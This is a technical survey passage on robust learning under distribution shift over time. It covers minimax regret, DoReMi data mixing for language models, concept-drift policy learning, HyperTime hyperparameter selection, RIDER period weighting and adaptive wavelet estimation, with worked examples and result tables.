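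Plain averaging also works unusually well for the newsvendor problem when demand shifts. *Beyond IID* (2022) studies decisions made from past data whose distributions lie within a given Wasserstein distance of the future one. For the newsvendor, the excess loss of plain averaging with ample data is proportional to that distance, and no method can achieve a better rate. In pricing, however, its excess loss can stay large however small the distance is. If past customers were all willing to pay exactly 10, averaging recommends a price of 10, and the seller sells nothing if the next customers will pay only 9.99. Lowering the recommended price by a suitable factor solves this problem. Protection against small shifts may therefore be worth more in pricing than in ordering stock.

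## Two ways to narrow the worst case: excess loss and limits on what may shift

Keehan and colleagues control how conservative training is through the size of the ambiguity set. Scoring models on excess loss also makes worst-case training less conservative, because a period that is hard for every model no longer dominates. Another option is to allow only part of the distribution to change, such as the distribution of outcomes for given inputs.

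### The worst excess loss

Agarwal and Zhang call their objective minimax regret optimisation (MRO). It subtracts from each period's loss the lowest loss $L_t^*$ that any model in the class could reach there:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_t\ \big[L_t(\theta) - L_t^*\big].$$

In the earlier example with a noisy and a quiet period, the subtraction removes the noise, so it no longer affects the forecast.

The resulting guarantee extends to mixtures of past periods. No single model can do better on a mixture than a separate best model for each of its periods, so the lowest loss on the mixture is at least $\sum_t \lambda_t L_t^*$. If the next period is such a mixture, then

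$$L_{T+1}(\theta) - L_{T+1}^*\ \le\ \sum_t \lambda_t\big[L_t(\theta) - L_t^*\big]\ \le\ \max_t\big[L_t(\theta) - L_t^*\big].$$

Minimising the worst-case excess loss bounds how far the model falls short of the best one available, but not the loss itself. A hospital that must keep missed cases below a fixed number would still want the DRO bound.

Agarwal and Zhang prove that, with finite data, the trained model's excess loss is with high probability at most the best achievable worst-case excess loss plus an error term. When the distributions are past periods, this term is roughly $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of records in the smallest period. Suppose a model predicts a quantity whose mean never changes but whose variance is 1 in most years and 25 in one. Ignoring the error term, the DRO guarantee allows a squared loss of up to 25 in any year, while the MRO guarantee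 limits it to 1 in the years when the variance is 1.

For squared loss and a convex class of models, the error term shrinks like $1/n$ if one model is best in every period, so halving it takes only twice as much data. DRO's worst-case loss can't converge faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ in general, because one model's loss varies more between samples than the difference between two models' losses does. Agarwal and Zhang also propose a scaled version that divides each period's excess loss by a factor that is larger for periods with fewer records. If one model is best in every period, a period with few records then no longer weakens the guarantee for the others.

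MRO does not always make the more sensible choice. This is their counterexample, with a small constant set to 0.01:

| Model | Loss in period 1 | Loss in period 2 | Largest loss | Largest excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

MRO selects B and DRO selects C, although B is 0.01 better than C in the first period and 0.50 worse in the second. MRO selects B because it measures first-period loss relative to model A, which does far better than B or C in that period but is useless in the second.

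The lowest losses $L_t^*$ must also be estimated from data. If a linear regression with 50 coefficients is fitted to 100 records, its expected training loss is only half the true noise variance. The other half then counts as excess loss, so a noisy period with few records can dominate again. Scoring the fitted model on held-out records instead overstates the lowest achievable loss, so the measured excess loss is too small and training may neglect the period.

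Minimising the worst-case excess loss takes more computation than Group DRO. Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm first trains a separate model for each period to estimate $L_t^*$. It then alternates between refitting a model to the weighted data and updating the weights as Group DRO does, but with excess loss in place of loss. Their analysis allows up to $n^2$ rounds of refitting. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* develops algorithms for the same objective that need less computation.

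### DoReMi: excess loss for choosing training data

The best-known use of this idea is in language models, which developers train on text from many sources, such as web pages, books and code. In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) treated each source, rather than each time period, as a group and used Group DRO on excess loss to decide how much text to take from each.

The method has three steps:

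1. Train a small reference model, with 280 million parameters, on a default mixture of the sources.
2. Train a proxy model of the same size by Group DRO, using its excess loss over the reference model, and record the average weight of each source over the whole run.
3. Use these average weights as the mixture for training a much larger model in the ordinary way.

The reference model's loss stands in for the unknown lowest loss. In the second step, the algorithm compares the two models' losses on every token (a word or part of a word), sets negative differences to zero, and averages the results to get the excess loss $\lambda_i$ of source $i$. It then updates the weights as Group DRO does, with $\lambda_i$ in place of the loss, and mixes in 0.1% of equal weights so that every source keeps some weight.

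Setting negative differences to zero reintroduces some noise. If the proxy's losses on two tokens are 2 and 4 and the reference model's are both 3, the models have the same average loss, but the recorded excess loss averages 0.5.

Xie and colleagues tested DoReMi on the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources, with a final model of 8 billion parameters. It raised the share of general web text from 11% to 61% and cut the share of arXiv papers from 11% to 0.4%. Average accuracy on five language tasks, mostly question answering, rose by 6.5 percentage points, and the model took 75,000 training steps to match the accuracy that a model trained on the default mixture reached after 200,000. The two small models added 8% to the computation.

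The final model predicted text from all 22 sources better, including those whose share had fallen. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable sources need few examples, which leaves room for more examples from sources the model can learn more from. In a test with smaller models, weighting sources by the proxy's loss without subtracting the reference loss did not achieve the same accuracy. This supports using excess loss, at least for sources that differ greatly in difficulty.

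The proxy is itself a model trained for the worst case, so the experiments also show how well such a model performs. The table gives the average loss per token, for the worst source and averaged over all sources:

| Parameters | Training | Worst source | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million | Ordinary, default mixture | 2.39 | 2.32 |
| | Group DRO (the proxy) | 2.33 | 2.27 |
| | Ordinary, DoReMi mixture | 2.19 | 2.13 |
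| 1 billion | Ordinary, default mixture | 1.94 | 1.87 |
| | Group DRO (the proxy) | 2.11 | 2.02 |
| | Ordinary, DoReMi mixture | 1.92 | 1.83 |

At the larger size, the proxy model did worse than ordinary training even on its worst source, but the mixture it produced was still useful. Xie and colleagues suspect the proxy did worse because Group DRO scales the loss of each example, whereas the final model is trained on more examples from the sources with high weights. For data over time, this suggests using worst-case training to choose the share of each period and then training a fresh model on that mixture.

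### Later tests of DoReMi

The gains have not been consistent. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared DoReMi with equal shares on six combinations of sources, using models with 160 million parameters. DoReMi's perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better) was 0.2 to 0.4 points lower on three combinations and 0.7, 5.3 and 6.9 points higher on the other three. These results are averages over sources, so they do not show whether DoReMi protected the worst source.

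They attribute the failures partly to DoReMi's update, which treats training on a source as if it helped only that source. Training on one source also changes the loss on others. The same problem could arise with time periods, since neighbouring years have much in common.

A poor reference model is another danger. *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) reports DoReMi runs under three labels, which appear to denote the reference mixture: the mixture of an existing model (OLMo), shares proportional to the size of each source, and equal shares. The equal-share runs did so much worse that the largest of them had a higher loss on all five tests than the smallest runs of the other two kinds, which used a fiftieth of the computing power.

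Chen, Hu and colleagues also trained their reference model on equal shares, which may have contributed to their weak results. But equal shares do not always fail. Xie and colleagues started from equal shares on a collection with eight sources and at first only matched the baseline. When they repeated the procedure with a reference model trained on the mixture from the first round, accuracy rose to about that of a mixture tuned on the test tasks.

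A newer comparison in *DataFlex* (2026) was more favourable to DoReMi, which had the lowest overall perplexity of three methods, including a fixed mixture. It did best on the two largest sources, so its advantage was not confined to small, neglected groups. The full procedure took 1.79 times as much computing time as the fixed mixture, because the final model was only three times the size of the two helper models.

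Newer methods often set the mixture without a worst-case objective. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe the method behind the Olmo 3 language models. They train many small models on different mixtures, fit a formula that predicts performance from the mixture proportions, and choose the mixture with the best predicted average. They consider this simpler to implement than DoReMi. DoReMi is still a standard baseline, for instance in *Minibatch Selection for Language Models via Partition Matroid Constrained Gradient Matching* (2026).

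Nobody appears to have published a test of DoReMi, or of any other method that minimises worst-case excess loss, on text grouped by date, although suitable data exist. *TiC-LM* (2025) provides 2.9 trillion tokens of web text in 114 collections from 2013 to 2024, and *TiMoE* (2025) divides web text into two-year periods and trains a separate model on each.

Such a test might find little benefit. The dates in *TiMoE* record when a program collected a page, so a recent period can contain much older writing. *R&B* (2025) notes that if examples are assigned to groups at random, no choice of shares should beat sampling the groups in fixed proportions. Periods that differ only slightly are close to that case. Using excess loss also doesn't change the ambiguity set, so it adds no protection against a steady trend that moves beyond the range of past periods.

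### Letting only the outcomes shift

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, narrow the set of distributions they guard against. They argue that a modeller can usually observe a change in the inputs and correct for it, so there is no need to prepare for the worst such change. A change in how outcomes depend on inputs cannot be observed until the new outcomes arrive, so they prepare for the worst case only in that relationship.

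Their method learns a policy, a rule that chooses an action for each person, such as which counselling programme to offer a job seeker. The outcome $Y$ is a reward, so the worst case is the lowest average reward. The ambiguity set keeps the distribution of inputs fixed and limits the change in outcomes separately for every input $x$:

$$\mathcal{Q} = \big\{Q : Q_X = P_X,\ \ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q_{Y\mid x}\,\|\,P_{Y\mid x}\big) \le \delta \ \text{ for every } x\big\}.$$

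Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under $Q$ of the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probabilities. The modeller chooses the radius $\delta$.

Suppose that half of all job seekers have an 80% chance of finding work and the other half have a 20% chance. With $\delta = 0.1$, these chances can fall to about 60% and 5%, so the worst overall rate is 33%. If a joint ball of the same radius also lets the inputs shift, the worst rate is 28%. This rate is lower partly because the share of people with poor prospects rises from 50% to 63%, a change the modeller could have seen.

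### Estimating the worst case from past decisions

Past data show only the outcome of the action that each person received. To estimate how a different policy would perform, Wang and colleagues first rewrite the worst-case reward for people with input $x$ as

$$\max_{\alpha > 0,\ \eta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[-\alpha\, e^{-(Y+\eta)/\alpha - 1} - \eta - \alpha\delta \ \Big|\ x\Big].$$

This replaces a search over all distributions with a search for two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\eta$, at each input. Because the expression is an ordinary average, the modeller can fit both numbers as smooth functions of $x$.

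The procedure divides the data into at least three parts and rotates their roles. It uses one part to fit $\alpha$, $\eta$ and the probability that a person with given inputs received each action. It uses a second part to fit a model that predicts the bracketed quantity from the inputs. On the remaining part, it averages these predictions and corrects them using people who received the action that the new policy would choose, giving more weight to those who were unlikely to receive it.

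The correction makes the estimator "doubly robust", meaning that an inaccurate model of past actions matters less if the predictions are good, and vice versa. The error in the estimated worst-case reward shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ even if the fitted functions converge more slowly. The learning algorithm then picks the policy with the highest estimate. Wang and colleagues prove that this policy's shortfall from the best policy in the class also shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, and that no algorithm can achieve a faster rate in general.

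### Comparison with a joint ambiguity set

Wang and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one by Si and colleagues, which lets inputs and outcomes shift together. In a simulation with five inputs and three actions, they scored each policy by its worst-case reward when only outcomes may shift. With 19,500 training records, the results were:

| Radius $\delta$ | Only outcomes may shift | Everything may shift |
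|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.231 | 0.066 |
| 0.1 | 0.168 | 0.062 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.022 |

This measure favours the new method because the method maximises it. In a more neutral test with $\delta = 0.1$, Wang and colleagues randomly altered the outcomes in 100 test datasets and recorded each policy's lowest average reward. The new method scored 0.217 and the joint method 0.202, a gain of about 7%. Random changes are milder than the worst case, so the two tests suggest that the benefit depends heavily on how close the drift is to the worst case.

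The methods also use different estimators, so the narrower set may not account for the whole difference. The new method again had the higher worst-case reward on records from a French experiment with public and private counselling for unemployed people. Neither comparison tracked real changes over time.

### When the assumption about the shift is wrong

If the inputs shift as well, the bound can fail. For example, if the share of job seekers with poor prospects rises to 63% while the chances in both groups fall as far as the set allows, the overall rate is 25%, below the bound of 33%. Wang and colleagues describe a correction that reweights the old data to match the new inputs, which would give the right bound of 25%.

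For temporal drift, however, the next period's inputs become available only once that period has begun. Reweighting also requires every kind of input in the new period to have occurred before. A hospital that switches to new diagnostic codes must translate the codes before it can reweight old records to resemble the new ones. ADAPT, the method for hospital records, makes the same assumption about what shifts, so it faces the same difficulty.

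Setting a separate limit for every input also excludes some futures. Suppose a rule change cuts the chance of finding work from 80% to 40% for a tenth of job seekers and affects nobody else. The KL divergence for that group is 0.38, which exceeds the limit of 0.1, so the narrower set excludes this future. A joint ball with a radius of 0.1 includes it, because the divergence averaged over everyone is only 0.04.

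The modeller also has to choose $\delta$, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that performance depends substantially on it. If both inputs and outcomes may shift, a compromise is to limit each separately. *TPO* (2026) does this when training language models on human preferences, with separate limits on changes in the preferences, the prompts and the shares of different groups. The modeller then does not have to rule out any of these changes in advance, but has more limits to set.

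## HyperTime: using the worst period only to choose a model's settings

Narrowing the set of possible shifts makes worst-case training less conservative, but the worst case still determines the model's parameters. A modeller can instead train by ERM and consider the worst case only when choosing the model's settings. *HyperTime* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for this.

Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the depth of a decision tree or the size of a network. A configuration gives a value to each of them. Ordinary tuning trains a model with each of many configurations, measures each model's loss on validation data kept out of training, and picks the configuration with the lowest loss.

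This leaves open which of several nearly equal configurations to prefer. When Zhang and colleagues plotted random configurations for the Electricity dataset, a lower validation loss generally went with a lower loss on later data. But among the lowest validation losses, configurations that tied could still have very different later losses. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) describes a similar pattern in networks that mostly differed only in their random starting values. They did equally well on ordinary test data, but their results on stress tests, such as pixelated images, varied much more, sometimes by a factor of ten.

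### Average loss first, worst period second

HyperTime divides the past data by date into $K$ periods and measures the validation loss $L_k(c)$ of configuration $c$ in each. With cross-validation, the modeller leaves out one period at a time, trains on the others and tests on the one left out, which takes $K$ training runs per configuration. A version that needs less computation trains one model per configuration and reserves the last part of every period for validation. Either way, each configuration has an average loss $L_{\text{avg}}(c)$ and a worst-period loss $L_{\text{worst}}(c)$.

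A lexicographic order ranks options by one criterion and uses another only to break ties, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before looking at the next. Exact ties in average loss are rare, so HyperTime counts configurations as tied if their average loss is within a tolerance $\kappa$ of the best. Among these, it picks the one with the lowest worst-period loss:

$$\hat c = \arg\min_{c \in \mathcal{C}_\kappa} L_{\text{worst}}(c), \qquad \mathcal{C}_\kappa = \Big\{c : L_{\text{avg}}(c) \le (1+\kappa)\min_{c'} L_{\text{avg}}(c')\Big\}.$$

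HyperTime is ordinary tuning on dated periods when $\kappa = 0$, and only the worst period matters when $\kappa$ is very large. Zhang and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 1%.

There are usually too many configurations to try all of them, so the search starts from one, tries small random changes, and keeps a change whenever the new configuration ranks higher in the lexicographic order. Zhang and colleagues have made the algorithm available in FLAML, an open-source tuning library.

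### An example with three configurations

Suppose three configurations have these validation losses:

| Configuration | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.140 | 0.160 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| B | 0.170 | 0.183 | 0.250 | 0.201 | 0.250 |
| C | 0.220 | 0.230 | 0.240 | 0.230 | 0.240 |

Ordinary tuning picks A. With a tolerance of 1%, any configuration with an average loss of up to 0.202 qualifies, so HyperTime compares A and B and picks B. B's average loss is 0.001 higher than A's, but its worst-period loss is 0.05 lower. C has the lowest worst-period loss but doesn't qualify, because its average loss is 15% above the best.

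The tolerance caps the increase in average loss at 0.002 regardless of the other configurations, but it does not limit the increase in any single period. For example, if the next period resembles period 1, B's loss will be 0.03 higher than A's. Suppose instead that the next period resembles period 3 with probability $p$ and is otherwise an even mixture of all three periods. B then has the lower expected loss if $p$ exceeds $0.001/0.051$, or about 2%.

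A weighted sum of the two losses has no such cap, and a 1% weight on the worst period is different from a 1% tolerance. With that weight, the sum is 0.2010 for A and 0.2015 for B, so A is still chosen.

### What the theorem guarantees

Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the loss in the next period. They describe one validation period, $k^*$, as the most similar to the future data, but their proof requires the two to have the same distribution. Let $c^*$ be the best configuration for period $k^*$. If $c^*$ is within the tolerance, then with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$ the expected loss of the chosen configuration $\hat c$ in the next period is at most

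$$\sqrt{\frac{\beta \ln(2/\epsilon)}{2n}} \;+\; \begin{cases} (1+\kappa)\,L_{\text{avg}}(c^*) & \text{if } L_{k^*}(\hat c) \le L_{\text{avg}}(\hat c),\\[2pt] L_{\text{worst}}(c^*) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\beta$ is the largest possible loss and $n$ is the number of validation records.

In the upper case, $\hat c$ does at least as well in period $k^*$ as on average, and the tolerance limits its average. In the lower case, its loss in period $k^*$ is at most its own worst-period loss, which can't exceed that of $c^*$, because otherwise HyperTime would have picked $c^*$. Under ordinary tuning, the corresponding limit is $K$ times as high, since a model can have a good average despite one very bad period.

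The modeller cannot check whether $c^*$ is within the tolerance without knowing which period will recur. In the example, if period 3 recurs, the best configuration is C, which is outside the 1% tolerance, so the theorem does not apply. A tolerance of 15% would include C but would also allow a much larger loss of average performance.

If the modeller tests one model on all the validation periods, the earlier bound for mixtures of past periods also applies, and it does not require this condition. Apart from sampling error, HyperTime minimises that bound among the configurations within the tolerance. Neither guarantee covers a trend that moves beyond the past range.

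Sampling error can be much larger than the differences that decide which configuration is chosen. With 5,000 validation records, a maximum loss of 1 and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the square-root term is 0.019, almost ten times the 0.002 that the tolerance allows in the example. The term should be larger still, because the proof assumes the configuration was fixed in advance, when it was in fact chosen using the same validation data. *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (Baranovski, 2026) corrects for this in a related bound. With 1,000 configurations, a similar correction would raise the term from 0.019 to 0.033. However, it requires a fixed list of configurations, and HyperTime uses earlier results to decide what to try next.

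### Results on electricity, ships and city temperatures

Zhang and colleagues first tuned gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, on three datasets:

- **Electricity:** a classification task with one year of training data and one year of test data, in two-month periods.
- **Vessel power:** predicting the power a ship uses, with 523,190 training records from four years in 12 periods, and 18,108 test records in seven.
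- **Temperature:** predicting daily maximum temperatures in cities from simulated climate data, with 40 years for training and 35 for testing, in five-year periods.

They compared HyperTime with the default settings and with three ordinary tuning methods: a random local search called CFO, Bayesian optimisation and Hyperband. The table gives the loss on test periods, averaged over five random seeds. The loss is one minus AUC for Electricity and root mean squared error for the other datasets.

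| Method | Electricity: average | Worst | Vessel: average | Worst | Temperature: average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 0.170 | 0.219 | 1,240 | 1,936 | 1.153 | 1.283 |
| CFO | 0.178 | 0.227 | 1,476 | 2,404 | 1.093 | 1.205 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 0.174 | 0.217 | 1,967 | 2,929 | 1.071 | 1.160 |
| Hyperband | 0.178 | 0.232 | 1,757 | 2,923 | 1.091 | 1.194 |
| HyperTime | 0.165 | 0.211 | 1,109 | 1,397 | 1.064 | 1.149 |

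HyperTime had the lowest loss in every column, but its gain was clear only on the vessel dataset. Its worst-period error there was 539 lower than with the default settings, with a standard deviation of 166 between runs. On the other two datasets, its lead over the next-best method was at most 0.011, while the standard deviations were around 0.04.

On Electricity and vessel power, all three ordinary methods had a higher average loss than the default settings. Tuning can overfit the validation data just as training can overfit the training data. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that in about 10% of cases, the configuration chosen by tuning did worse on new data than the default or the first one tried.

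### Most of the gain came from the dates

HyperTime differs from CFO in two ways, since it splits the validation data by date and also considers the worst period. Zhang and colleagues tested each change separately:

| Validation data | Choice by | Electricity: average | Worst | Vessel: average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | Average only (CFO) | 0.1781 | 0.2274 | 1,476 | 2,404 |
| Shuffled | Average, then worst | 0.1825 | 0.2286 | 1,443 | 2,241 |
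| Split by date | Average only | 0.1689 | 0.2106 | 1,169 | 1,669 |
| Split by date | Average, then worst (HyperTime) | 0.1653 | 0.2112 | 1,109 | 1,397 |

On vessel power, splitting by date accounted for 84% of the improvement in average error and 73% of the improvement in the worst period. When the data is shuffled, the training and validation sets contain records from the same weeks, so a configuration that overfits to those weeks can still score well.

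On vessel power, considering the worst period lowered the worst-period error by another 16% and the average error by 5%. On Electricity, it lowered the average loss slightly but did not improve the worst-period loss (0.2112 against 0.2106). With shuffled data, it made both Electricity losses slightly worse, which is unsurprising because shuffled groups differ only by chance.

Zhang and colleagues also tried choosing settings by the worst period alone, by the worst period first and the average second, and by weighted sums of the two with 1% to 20% of the weight on the worst period. HyperTime did better than all of these on both datasets, which supports giving priority to the average.

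Splitting by date can weaken the final model if the validation records are left out of its training data. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, compared ways of splitting eight industrial datasets. Compared with the usual practice of validating on the latest data before deployment, a random split improved scores by 2.2% on average but made them much less stable between runs. Training on the latest data and validating on earlier records gave the same improvement with little loss of stability. They conclude that recent records are more useful for training than for validation. The version of HyperTime that needs less computation reserves the latest records for validation, so the modeller should retrain the chosen configuration on all the data.

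### Neural networks and robust training

On the Yearbook portraits from Wild-Time, Zhang and colleagues tuned a network's size and structure as well as its training settings. Accuracy on later portraits, averaged over three seeds, was:

| Method | Average | Worst period |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, untuned | 77.7% | 65.2% |
| LISA, untuned | 83.5% | 70.7% |
| ERM, tuned by CFO | 83.9% | 73.1% |
| ERM, tuned by HyperTime | 84.6% | 73.9% |
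| LISA, tuned by CFO | 84.2% | 65.8% |
| LISA, tuned by HyperTime | 85.1% | 71.9% |

Most of the improvement over untuned ERM came from ordinary tuning, and HyperTime added less than one point. The gain was larger for LISA, which trains on blended examples. LISA's worst-period accuracy was 6.1 points higher with HyperTime than with CFO. But adding LISA to HyperTime lowered worst-period accuracy by 2.0 points, while raising average accuracy by 0.5 points.

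HyperTime also scored higher than untuned ERM on the other five Wild-Time tasks, by 1.0 to 6.8 points on average and 0.6 to 7.8 in the worst period. Zhang and colleagues did not report ordinary tuning on those tasks, so the gains may come mostly from tuning itself rather than from using the worst period. On the paper-title task, for example, the search could choose up to 8,000 training updates instead of the benchmark's 6,000, which had covered only part of the data. The largest average gain was on hospital readmission, where HyperTime scored 54.8 and ERM 48.0, but Yao and colleagues had obtained 61.3 with ERM.

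### Why it costs little when drift is mild

If the periods are similar, a configuration's worst-period loss is close to its average, so HyperTime usually picks a configuration much like the one ordinary tuning would pick. When the choices differ, the tolerance limits how much the average loss can rise. For a model with an error rate of 20%, a tolerance of 1% allows the average error over past periods to rise by at most 0.2 percentage points. GroupDRO-T's performance on past records fell by more than that in every Wild-Time task.

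A noisy period also does less damage than in Group DRO, because it gets no extra weight in training. It can still determine which of several nearly equal configurations is chosen if it has the highest loss under every configuration.

The cap applies to validation loss, so loss on later data can rise by more than the cap allows. When the Electricity data were shuffled, considering the worst period raised the average test loss by 2.5%, more than the 1% tolerance, though this difference is well within the noise.

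### A choice among the models available

HyperTime cannot make a model more robust than the best configuration within the tolerance. If every such configuration relies on the same misleading shortcut, they will all fail when that shortcut stops working. Zhang and colleagues also did not include the amount of training history in their search spaces, so the search could not adapt to a trend by dropping old data.

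Holzinger and Colletti trained four families of network to sort scientific papers by subject, and all four lost similar amounts on later papers, between 2.7 and 3.4 points of AUC. On the yearbook portraits, the steadiest network lost only 7 points of accuracy over time, about half as much as the most accurate networks. But it fell from 69% to 62%, so it was still much less accurate than those networks on later years. A tolerance of 1% would rightly have excluded it.

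Results on past periods may also not show which configuration is robust. Choosing by the worst group works well when the same groups recur. *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports that on the waterbird and celebrity photographs, accuracy on the worst group fell sharply when the researchers tuned for average accuracy rather than worst-group accuracy. But future periods may be unlike any past group. In a house-price experiment in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts* (2026), changing one setting barely moved the worst validation error (0.3534 to 0.3543), while the worst test error ranged from 0.61 to 0.75.

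HyperTime can also exclude the right configuration before it compares worst periods, because its average gives every past period equal weight. Baranovski used US earnings data to choose the best single predictor of pay, which changed from sex to education in 1983. With 2,000 workers per year, selection with equal weights did not fully switch to education until 1990, while validating on the latest year alone led to the fastest switch. In flight-delay data, where changes in the best predictor seldom lasted, equal weights did best once there were at least 250 flights per month.

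Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, use the data to choose how far back to look when comparing two models. Their method tries windows of different lengths and prefers a long one unless its result differs from those of shorter windows by more than noise would explain. The better model goes on to the next round of a knockout tournament. On 16 years of apartment sales in Dubai, this gave a mean squared error of 0.071, compared with 0.095 when the whole validation history counted equally. On the share of deep-learning papers among machine-learning preprints, which changes slowly, using the whole history did slightly better than the adaptive window.

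## Weighting past periods or forecasting the trend instead

Han and colleagues use the data to decide how far back to look when comparing models. The same decision arises in training, where old records can help or mislead. Some methods choose how much weight to give each past period, and others forecast what the next model should look like. Both kinds of method use the order of the periods, which Group DRO over single periods ignores, and neither optimises for the worst case.

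### When a longer history stops helping

In *When the Past Misleads*, Yao, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on recent periods and then kept adding older ones. This is a different group from the one behind Wild-Time. In simulated data without drift, a longer history improved AUC, but the gains soon levelled off. Under concept shift, adding older periods could lower AUC. Covariate shift, which leaves the right answers unchanged, made no significant difference on its own, but it complicated the effect of concept shift.

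The researchers then used 12 years of records to predict which students would stay enrolled at 23 minority-serving community colleges in the US. For each length of history, they estimated both kinds of shift and related them to AUC, allowing for lasting differences between colleges. Concept shift was again a key reason why longer histories did worse. They estimated concept shift by comparing the outcomes of similar students in the training and test data, then removing whatever covariate shift could predict. If the two kinds of shift grow together, this also removes some real concept shift, so the division between them is approximate.

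Predictions also became less fair when marginalised groups' data drifted differently from their peers' data. Data from a given year can be out of date for one group of students but still useful for another, so a single weight for the whole year cannot suit both.

### Weights for drift without a direction

Weighted ERM minimises a weighted sum of the losses on past periods,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta_k\, \hat L_{T+1-k}(\theta),$$

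where $\beta_k$ is the weight of the period $k$ steps before the next one, and the weights are non-negative and sum to one. This is the same as ordinary training on one mixture of past periods. Group DRO guards against all such mixtures, while weighted ERM needs a good guess at the right one.

*Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* presents RIDER, a method that derives this guess from a model of random drift. The model divides all possible examples into many small bins that are equally likely under a common parent distribution. In each period, it multiplies each bin's probability by a random positive factor with a mean of 1. The factors are independent between bins but correlated over time, so neighbouring periods can resemble each other. The model describes the drift that remains after the modeller has accounted for trends and seasons.

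Let $W^t$ be a bin's factor in period $t$, and let $r_k$ be the number of bins divided by the number of records in the period $k$ steps back. With many bins and large samples, the expected excess loss in the next period is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(W^{T+1} - \sum_k \beta_k W^{T+1-k}\Big)^2\Big] + \sum_k \beta_k^2\, r_k.$$

The first term is the drift that the weighted past periods do not reproduce, and the second is sampling noise. The best weights minimise their sum. The result gives the average size of the error under this model of drift, whereas the DRO guarantee is an upper limit that holds for every distribution in a set.

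For example, suppose two past periods have equal numbers of records, and the factors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring periods and 0.64 between periods two steps apart. With unlimited records, the latest period should get a weight of 0.9. Its weight falls to 0.7 if $r_k$ is 0.2 and to 0.57 if $r_k$ is 1. Familiar practices are special cases of this weighting. Pooling is best when sampling noise dominates. When drift dominates, the best weights fall mostly on the latest period or decline exponentially, depending on how the factors are correlated over time.

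The modeller cannot observe the factors, but the model implies that drift increases the error of every average in the same proportion. Weights that predict easily measured averages well should therefore also work well for the loss. RIDER predicts each past period's averages, such as the mean of each input, from those of earlier periods and picks the weights that give the smallest squared errors. Averages of inputs alone can miss concept shift. A simpler version blends equal, latest-only and exponential weights and tunes the blend by cross-validation.

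### Portraits, stock markets and taxi rides

The researchers tested the simpler version on the Yearbook portraits, using networks that the Wild-Time team had already trained with 11 methods. They kept the features each network had learned and trained a small new network on top of them with RIDER's weights. Average accuracy on later portraits rose for ten of the 11 methods, including ERM (from 80.9% to 84.0%), and fell slightly for Group DRO (from 76.4% to 76.2%). The researchers report no scores for a new top network trained with equal weights, so some of the gain may come from the retraining itself.

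With the same weighting step on top, Group DRO's features gave accuracy 7.8 points lower than ERM's features, a gap well outside the variation between the three networks trained with each method. Much of Group DRO's deficit must therefore lie in its features, which better weights in a final step did not fix.

A test of RIDER used a linear model, refitted every week from 2006 to 2012, to predict the next day's volatility for 15 stock indices. RIDER had significantly lower error than weighting past data equally or using only the last ten weeks. It did about as well as exponential weighting, and on average its weights were close to exponential.

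The taxi experiment is better evidence for estimating the weights. The task was to predict ride durations in New York in late December 2022 from the same season in 2019, 2020 and 2021. To judge which year was most similar, the researchers compared travel speeds in November 2022 with those of the three previous Novembers. RIDER usually gave no weight to 2020, the first pandemic year, and slightly more weight to 2019 than to 2021. Its error was significantly lower than that of pooling the years or using 2021 alone. Recency weighting would have favoured 2021, and Group DRO would have guarded against a repeat of 2020. RIDER benefited here from data on conditions shortly before the target period, which are not always available.

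### Adapting to an unknown amount of drift

RIDER assumes that drift has kept the same statistical pattern over time. Baby, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift*, make no such assumption. They estimate the latest value of a changing mean from a sequence of noisy observations. Averaging a window of recent observations would work if the modeller knew the best window length, but that depends on the unknown drift.

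The method avoids choosing a window. In its simplest form, it rewrites the sequence as an overall average plus differences between neighbouring blocks of 1, 2, 4 and more observations (Haar wavelet coefficients). It sets differences below a noise threshold to zero and shrinks the others by the same threshold, then rebuilds the sequence and takes the last value as the estimate. When the sequence is stable, most differences become zero, so the estimate is an average over a long period. After a jump, the large differences remain and keep the old data from distorting the estimate.

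With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate $\hat\mu$ of the latest mean $\mu$ satisfies

$$|\hat\mu - \mu| \;\le\; \kappa\, \min_{r}\, \max\Big\{B(r),\ \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt r}\Big\}.$$

Here $\sigma$ measures the noise, and $B(r)$ is the largest gap between the latest mean and the average of the true means over the last 1, 2, 4, ... observations, up to $r$. Suppose $\sigma = 1$ and the mean last jumped 16 observations ago. A window of 16 then has $B = 0$ and noise of 0.25, so the minimum is at most 0.25 however different the earlier data were. $\kappa$ grows only with logarithms of the length of the history, but it is about 140 for 1,000 observations and 95% confidence. The bound is too loose to use as an error limit, but it shows that the method adapts nearly as well as someone who knew the best window.

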